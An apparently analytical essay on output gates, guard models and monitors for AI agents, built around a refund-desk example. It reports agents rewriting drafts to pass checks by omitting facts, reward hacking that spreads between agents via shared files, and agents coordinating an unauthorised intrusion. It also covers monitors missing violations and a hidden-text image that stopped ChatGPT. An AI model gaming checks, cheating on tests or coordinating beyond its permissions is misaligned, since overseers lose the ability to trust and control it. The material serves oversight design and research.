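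Rewording can't fix every fault. In *LEANGUARD*, an agent could repair some blocked calls by changing a value, but others required an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer, or no call at all. Likewise, the billing agent can change $400 to $40, but if it never checked whether the customer was eligible for a refund, it must do that before writing anything. The guard model in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an "update" verdict, which requires a new plan from the agent, and a "refuse" verdict, which requires the agent to decline in plain text and stop.

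The gate can also have another model rewrite the message. *RAIL Guard* (2026) can send a low-scoring text to a safety-tuned model with an explanation of what failed, or return the results so the original model can try again. A separate model may be less likely to repeat the agent's mistake, but at the refund desk it would also need the ledger. Otherwise, it might make the sentence more polite and leave the wrong amount in.

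### Limits on the number of attempts

An agent may never produce an acceptable draft, for instance because the ledger is offline. Without a retry limit, it would keep trying while the customer waited, and each attempt would give a bad draft another chance to pass.

The benefit of each extra revision falls quickly. If every revision has an 80% chance of fixing the fault, the first fixes 80 of 100 faulty drafts, the second 16 and the third about 3. Later revisions probably do worse, because the remaining drafts are the difficult ones. Low limits therefore make sense, and g-AMIE's limit of three revisions is typical. *OSGuard* (2026), which checks agents that operate a computer, allows two retries.

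Designs differ more in what they do when the attempts run out. *Think Before You Act* (2026) allows two revisions for actions that change data and one for hand-offs. The agent's next proposal then goes ahead unchecked, so the check can't block the agent forever. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guardrail instead blocks the tool call permanently after the last failed retry and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

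The second approach is clearly better for the refund desk. Under the first, an agent that replaced $400 with $450 could send the new promise unchecked, just after having trouble with the amount. Letting the last attempt through is more reasonable when a stalled agent would do more harm than a faulty message.

*Think Before You Act* leaves rejected drafts and feedback out of the agent's conversation history. This keeps old criticism from piling up in the model's input, but the agent may repeat the same mistake in its next message. A gate that copies this design needs to log the rejected drafts separately.

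### Rewrites that pass by saying less

Suppose the first draft was "We charged you twice in March because you have two subscriptions. A refund of $400 is due. Both subscriptions renew on 1 April." The gate rejects it because of the amount, and the agent returns "We have reviewed your March charges and will make any adjustment that is due." The new draft passes because a ledger rule finds no wrong amount and a guard model finds no forbidden promise, but it omits that the customer has two subscriptions and that both are about to renew.

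Because omissions are hard to detect, an agent can satisfy most checks by removing claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns of a similar problem in a system that repeatedly revises an agent's instructions until a language model approves them. The revisions can "converge on the grader rather than on the task". The system allows three attempts for each kind of rejection, then aborts and restores the last good version.

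The gate can prevent this by comparing the rewrite with the first draft. It could list the facts in the original, mark the ones the assessor rejected and require the rewrite to keep the rest. In this example, the renewal date would have to stay. The feedback could also be narrower, such as "Replace $400 with $40 and keep everything else." The revised draft should then go through every check again.

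### Redactions and stock replies

Redaction suits text that is sensitive but not essential, such as a password or another customer's address. It works badly when the faulty words are the main point of the message. "A refund of [removed] is due" is true, but the customer will have to ask how much. A redaction can also change the meaning of what remains. If the gate removes the last five words of "We won't charge you again unless you reactivate your subscription", the promise becomes unconditional. The gate should therefore check the redacted text as a new message.

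When an agent writes its own refusal, the refusal can leak the information it is meant to protect. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine configurations of models that already had a protected value in their input. In 52 of 895 adversarial trials, the final answer contained the value, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it while declining the request. Three configurations never leaked the value. A notice with fixed wording avoids the problem, while a refusal that an agent writes needs to pass the gate like any other message.

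A stock reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" can also mislead by suggesting that the agent had no answer, when the gate rejected the one it had. The customer may conclude that the company has no record of the double charge. The template could just as easily say, "We have a reply about your refund but need to check it."

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when someone asked who he was, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, removed the text it had already displayed and showed the error "I'm unable to produce a response." Users then had to open a new chat to continue, according to Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024).

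Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that the filter was part of the ChatGPT product rather than the model.

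OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later removed the block on the name David Mayer, saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", but it didn't explain the blocks on other names. OpenAI wouldn't comment on individual cases, according to *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times article that Deccan Herald carried.

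At least one of the rules has a plausible reason. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica infers that complaints about invented facts probably explain the other names too. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed this inference as speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended it in a comment there. The evidence is good for Hood but weaker for the others. Zittrain said he had never asked to be excluded, and the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, worked normally.

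If the purpose was to prevent false accusations, the rule was far too broad. It blocked true statements about Hood along with false ones, and it couldn't tell apart people with the same name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A narrower rule could have escalated only sentences that linked a blocked name to a crime.

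The block also gave outsiders a way to interrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user wouldn't have known why. If the refund desk had such a rule, anyone who could put the forbidden name into a document the agent reads might be able to prevent a reply.

Because the error message gave no reason, users couldn't tell whether the cause was a privacy rule, a legal precaution or a bug, and many suspected a cover-up. Turley, a law professor on the list, told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. An unexplained rule is hard to correct because the people who could point out a mistake don't know that the rule exists or what it is for.

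### Deleting text after display

The ChatGPT filter removed text that users had already begun to read, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has done the same with complete passages. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek started to write about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced the answer with an apology that the subject was beyond its scope. The German broadcaster DW received an answer about Taiwan's status that disappeared within seconds and was replaced with "Let's talk about something else."

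Chatbots still sometimes remove text after displaying it. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which researchers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China. On two occasions, text appeared and then vanished. The researchers had saved DeepSeek's visible reasoning a few seconds after asking whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. Most users don't save their screens and would have only their memory of what appeared.

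Retracting a message doesn't make the user forget it. If the billing agent's promise of a $400 refund is deleted from the chat, the customer still expects $400, but she no longer has the text she would need to dispute a smaller refund. It would be better to leave the message visible and add "We gave you the wrong amount. Your refund is $40, not $400." Deletion makes sense for text that does more harm the longer it is visible, such as another customer's address, but the operator should still treat that address as disclosed. In both cases, the log should keep what the customer saw, with restricted access if it is sensitive.

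### Notice or silence

Suppose the gate withholds the message "Cancel by 31 March or we will charge both subscriptions again". If the customer gets no notice, she has no reason to act before the deadline. A notice that a reply is under review would let her phone the company and give her something to appeal against.

But a notice also reveals information. An attacker can try different wordings and use the notices to learn which ones the gate blocks. A customer who learns that the company is reviewing a settlement offer may hold out for more money. In rare cases, such as a fraud investigation, even the existence of a message is confidential.

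Most of these problems concern what is in the notice. It can include the subject, a date for the answer and a phone number for urgent matters without quoting the draft or naming the rule. When even the existence of a held reply is secret, the operator can send every customer the same message at the start: "You will have an answer by Thursday. If it's urgent, call us." This reveals nothing about any individual case, and the customer still knows when to complain. Silence is easier to defend when nobody expects the message, as with an advertisement that an agent wrote on its own initiative.

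Silent suppression can be much more common than visible blocking. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent DeepSeek's R1 model 646 prompts on topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. Four prompts produced an error message and eight a blank reply. In 72 other cases, the model's reasoning addressed the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Only 4 of these 84 cases showed any sign of blocking. The keyword measure is crude because an answer could discuss a topic in other words. The omissions may also result from the model's training instead of a filter, though the effect on the user is much the same.

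The explanation should come from the gate, because the agent may not have information about what happened. When a reporter asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to name Mayer, it replied that it could normally mention any name. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models often explain their own behaviour confidently, even though these explanations aren't factual accounts of what caused it.

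### How users respond to refusals and partial answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate 3,840 chatbot responses, which ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer. Each participant received a question and an innocent or malicious motive for asking it. Flat refusals got the worst ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Refusals that gave a reason did somewhat better, especially on how transparent the chatbot seemed. Partial answers were the best alternative to a full answer, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

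This isn't a good reason for an operator to send partial answers. The study's partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. They resemble the billing agent's rewrite about "any adjustment that is due", so customers might give a good rating in a satisfaction survey to a reply that costs them money. The participants were also playing a role and had no refund at stake. A partial answer that says what it leaves out might keep some of the benefit, but the study didn't test one.

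A gate's notice should attribute the delay to the company's check, without implying that the user's request was wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none and only 6% cited the system's own policy. In another 2% of all responses, a safety filter returned an error, which Li and colleagues call "a maximally bare refusal". Telling someone that a request is wrong may be fair if the request is harmful, but it would insult a customer who only asked for her own refund.

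### Who checks the gate

Someone other than the people who write the gate's rules should regularly read what it has withheld. The operator should sample withheld and released messages separately, because a random sample of all messages would include too few withheld ones. If a gate withholds 50 of every 1,000 messages, for example, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them. For revised messages, the operator should also compare the first draft with the final text.

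Even a separate sample can miss rare but serious mistakes, so the operator should also search the log for withheld messages that mention deadlines, cancellations or overcharging and read those first.

Appeals find mistakes that samples miss, but only if customers know that a message was withheld. Suppose the gate wrongly withholds 100 messages, and one in five affected customers would complain if notified. The operator would get 20 complaints if it sent notices and perhaps none if it didn't, so an operator that judges the gate by complaints will think the silent version is better. A different reviewer should handle the appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should deliver the message and look for others that the same rule blocked. People like Turley, whom a rule affects even if they never use the system, also need a way to complain.

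In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) describe a design where monitoring agents report to a coordinator. They ask for several of these safeguards: explicit rules for human override, audit trails and a clear division of responsibility between developers and operators. Their better detector wrongly flagged 11.4% of harmless messages in a synthetic test, so they consider blocking legitimate users a practical risk. They also warn that the same tools could restrict legitimate expression.

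The operator itself may want to suppress the truth. If it added a rule that no reply may admit to overcharging, the gate would block "We charged you twice in March" even though the sentence is accurate. Access controls that stop agents from tampering with the gate don't prevent this, because the operator is allowed to change the rules.

An operator can limit its own use of the gate to some extent. It can keep a list of facts that the gate may correct or briefly delay but never suppress, such as billing errors, cancellation deadlines and safety warnings. It can require a second person to approve new rules, and keep the log where the people who write the rules can't edit it. But an operator that wants to hide something can drop these measures, so customers need an outside auditor with access to the log. Qiu and colleagues could audit DeepSeek from outside because R1 displays its reasoning,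 which they could compare with its answers. An output gate hides the drafts, so an outsider can't compare them with the released messages unless the operator provides them.

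## Failures that message-by-message checking cannot see

A gate can release harmful information even when its operator is honest and its assessor reads each message well, because some harm isn't visible in any single message. The same words can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. *CST* (2026), which presents a tool for forum moderators, gives the example of the reply "I agree", which may support an exclusionary remark or an objection to one. To account for context, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped chat messages into 50-line conversations before classifying them.

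A gate can deal with part of this problem by giving the assessor the conversation so far. That doesn't help when the other relevant messages came from a different agent in a different conversation.

### Three harmless facts that identify a person

Suppose a company with 600 employees has several AI agents that answer staff questions. An employee makes a large anonymous gift to the company's charity appeal, and a colleague asks three of the agents about it.

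| Agent | What it discloses about the donor | Employees who fit this fact | Employees who fit all the facts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Works in the Leeds office | 40 | 40 |
| Personnel | Joined in 2019 | 60 | 4 |
| Facilities | Cycles to work | 150 | 1 |

The gate's policy is to withhold any message that narrows the donor down to fewer than 20 people. All three messages pass because even the most revealing one fits 40 employees, but together they identify the donor. A gate that kept a running count of the employees who fit every message so far would have withheld the second one.

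*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests agents on scenarios in which no single agent can observe the sensitive fact, but a questioner can derive it from several agents' answers. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for what to ask, so their tests approximate the worst case, since a real questioner would first have to work out which facts to combine.

Setting a limit for each agent doesn't solve the problem. For agents that work in sequence, such a limit can take the form:

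I(O; S) ≤ ε

Mutual information measures how much an agent's output reveals about its private data. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that every agent can stay within its limit on this measure while the whole chain leaks significantly more, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, controls on individual steps address this kind of disclosure less than any other.

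Long conversations don't necessarily leak more and more. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns of conversations that ran for up to 20, and later turns added little. Turns that requested confirmation of a protected value led to a disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. These were disclosures of the protected values themselves, which a good check on single messages could catch, so the results are weak evidence about facts that are sensitive only in combination.

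### What it costs to check the whole exchange

An assessor that rereads the conversation before every release has much more to read. For n messages of L tokens each, the totals are:

- Each message alone: n × L
- The whole conversation each time: L × n(n + 1)/2

For 50 messages of 100 tokens each, checking every message alone means processing 5,000 tokens, while rechecking the whole conversation after each message means processing 127,500, about 25 times as many. Software can reduce this computation by reusing its earlier work on the same text. The operator could also check the conversation only every ten messages, but then harmful combinations of messages might go out between checks.

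Rereading one conversation wouldn't protect the donor if the colleague had a separate conversation with each agent. The gate would need a record of everything each employee had received from any agent. Even that record wouldn't be enough if three employees asked one question each and compared answers. The gate would have to treat the whole staff as a single reader, and it could then block an answer to one employee because another had asked a harmless question.

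Such a record is itself a privacy risk. To count how many people fit the disclosed facts, the gate needs the donor's identity, or at least the personnel data that would reveal it. It also needs a history of what each employee asked. Anyone who gained access to the record would learn more than the three agents had disclosed. An operator can limit the danger by tracking only a short list of secrets and deleting entries when they no longer matter, but the gate would then miss combinations that aren't on the list.

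A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still miss violations. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studies how individually permissible messages can together lead an agent to break a rule, for instance by switching off audit logging. Monitors received the policy and the same messages as the agent, and had to predict whether the agent would commit a violation. When thresholds set on neutral conversations were applied to conversations with incentives or pressure, Gemini 4 Argon caught 66% of the violations and GPT-6 Astra caught 1%. The thresholds were part of the problem, since one that suits ordinary conversations may not suit others. Nearly all the monitors' warnings were correct when they could also read the action the agent had taken, which suggests that violations are much easier to recognise than to predict.

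### When the author and the assessor make the same mistakes

An assessor may have all the relevant text and still accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Suppose 2% of an agent's messages are wrong. If the assessor's errors are independent of the agent's and it misses 10% of wrong messages, the share of all messages that are wrong and get through is:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

If the assessor shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of this agent's errors, the share is:

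0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%

In 100,000 messages, that means 1,200 errors reach users instead of 200. The gate still stops 800. But an operator who had tested the assessor on another agent's errors might have measured the 10% miss rate and expected only 200 errors to get through.

These rates are invented, but there is good evidence that language models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

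| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second, after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy and other features. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. If an operator buys the agent from one company and the assessor from another, the two models' errors are therefore less independent than the operator might expect.

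Kim and colleagues also had one model grade the others using its own answers as the key. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An assessor that calculates the refund itself and compares it with the draft could fail in the same way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Their measure builds on an older one:

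k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which means they have half of the possible agreement above 82%. The newer measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

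Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

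In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even between models from different developers. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. The models are now old, and they were tested on exam questions, which differ from refund notices.

Newer results partly conflict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between ordinary language models and a different kind of judging model. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

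Those overlaps are small, but they could be above chance. If two models err independently on 15% of cases each, they will both be wrong on only about 8% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. So a second model may catch many of the first one's errors even if their errors are not independent.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Some records of the same-model reviews were poor, and Song excluded one run because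 its origin was uncertain. The test also used planted errors instead of the writing model's own mistakes, which an assessor with the same blind spots would be most likely to miss.

Models also tend to rate their own work too favorably in the conversation where they produced it, a related bias that an operator can mostly avoid by having the work rated in a fresh conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and actions in both settings. In the coding test, the chance that working code got a higher rating than broken code was 99% in a fresh conversation, but 89% when the model rated its code in the same reply that contained it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction when they rated it in the conversation that produced it as when they rated it in a fresh one.

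This leniency came mainly from the code's position in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't cause the leniency by itself. A gate should therefore send each draft to the assessor in a new conversation, even if the agent and the assessor are the same model. Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on other models' work can make a self-checking model look better than it is.

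A fixed rule that compares the amount with the ledger is less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, because it shares no training with it. But if the ledger is wrong, both the rule and the agent will be wrong.

### What agents do to one another

A gate controls what reaches the user, but agents can also influence each other. Chidichimo describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators identified about 1,200 communicating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. A gate on replies to users would not have checked those messages and files.

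*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on how bad behaviour spreads between agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

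The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, many of which worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' submissions. Each submission was usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Shared file contained only honest work | 4% |
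| Shared file contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Same, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer had checked the cheat and almost always rejected it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then worked with the cheat in their shared file cheated too. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat that an automatic check had marked as rejected.

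Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. An accepted cheat signals permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. The file also supplies working code that passes the faulty test, and labeling the cheat as rejected doesn't remove that code. A refund desk could have the same problem if its gate blocks a promise of $400 but leaves the draft in the case notes. The next agent on the case might take the amount from there.

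Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the file had no labels, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation. When agents were given a new problem and an empty file, 70% of those whose earlier file had contained an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting new agents regularly might therefore limit the spread of cheating.

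Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But on the second problem in those networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when its file contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that correctly rejecting a bad output may not end its influence, but they don't show how often agents at a refund desk would copy a bad promise.

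Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop the spread. Chidichimo tested deletion in a different setting, where several messages led an agent to break a rule. If h is how strongly the agent leans towards the forbidden action and M is the full set of messages, the effect of deleting message i is:

δ = h(M) − h(M without i)

If three messages each make the same false claim, δ is close to zero for each of them, because deleting one leaves the other two. Each message therefore looks harmless, although together they cause the violation. Across 1,670 test conversations, the agents broke the rule 93% of the time with all the messages present. Deleting the single message with the largest δ reduced that rate to 45%, while deleting a group that the method had selected reduced it to 6%. In conversations with three interchangeable messages, the agents still broke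 the rule 99% of the time after one was deleted.

Deleting messages can also damage good decisions. In recorded games where players try to vote out hidden impostors, the same method cut an agent's correct votes against one impostor from 92% to 54%. The method finds which messages support a decision, but someone still has to judge whether the decision is bad. A refund desk that deleted every blocked draft from its case notes might lose correct information about why the customer wrote.

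### Limits of computation

Better models won't remove every limit on filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain kinds of efficient filter cannot work for some language models. The revised version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The filters sit outside the model. A filter's builders can send prompts to the model and study its replies, but the filter can't inspect the model's internals when in use. The proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles take a set amount of computation to solve and have no shortcut for an outsider. Cryptographers have proposed several, but the security of these proposals rests on unproved assumptions.

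There are two main theorems:

- **Prompts.** For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.
- **Outputs.** For every model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a way of measuring harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

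The theorem about outputs holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model, because the harm depends on what happens later in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to that outcome in advance.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI safe, and that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. Their theorems show only that no such filter works for every possible model. They don't show that filters fail on a particular model in use, or that access to the internals would be enough.

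The theorems give no error rate for ordinary messages. The researchers describe the models in their proofs as contrived and note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge, as with a refund amount that an assessor can check against the ledger. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

One defense of contrived examples is that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed to be a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but a filter that misses some failures can still be useful.

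Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, add a more basic limit without disputing these theorems. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a text breaks it. This is because a perfect filter would itself be such a procedure.

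An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, but no algorithm can always tell whether a statement of arithmetic is false or whether a program would ever take a harmful action. Policies against such statements or programs are therefore undecidable, and any filter that blocks every text an undecidable policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Ball and colleagues add that even when a perfect filter exists, it may take too much computation to use.

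Amer and colleagues note that if the model's replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because there are only finitely many possible replies. Even for an undecidable policy, a filter's average error in ordinary use can be made as low as anyone likes. A filter could pass only a finite list of permitted texts, and if the list covered nearly all the replies the model writes, it would rarely block a good one. A refund desk that lets agents send only approved templates does something similar. These low error rates apply only to ordinary use, and deliberate evasion lowers a filter's accuracy.

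Checking actions is easier than checking a program's text in one respect. A monitor that observes every action and can stop any of them can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions, but no filter can always tell from the text whether the program will ever take a forbidden action.
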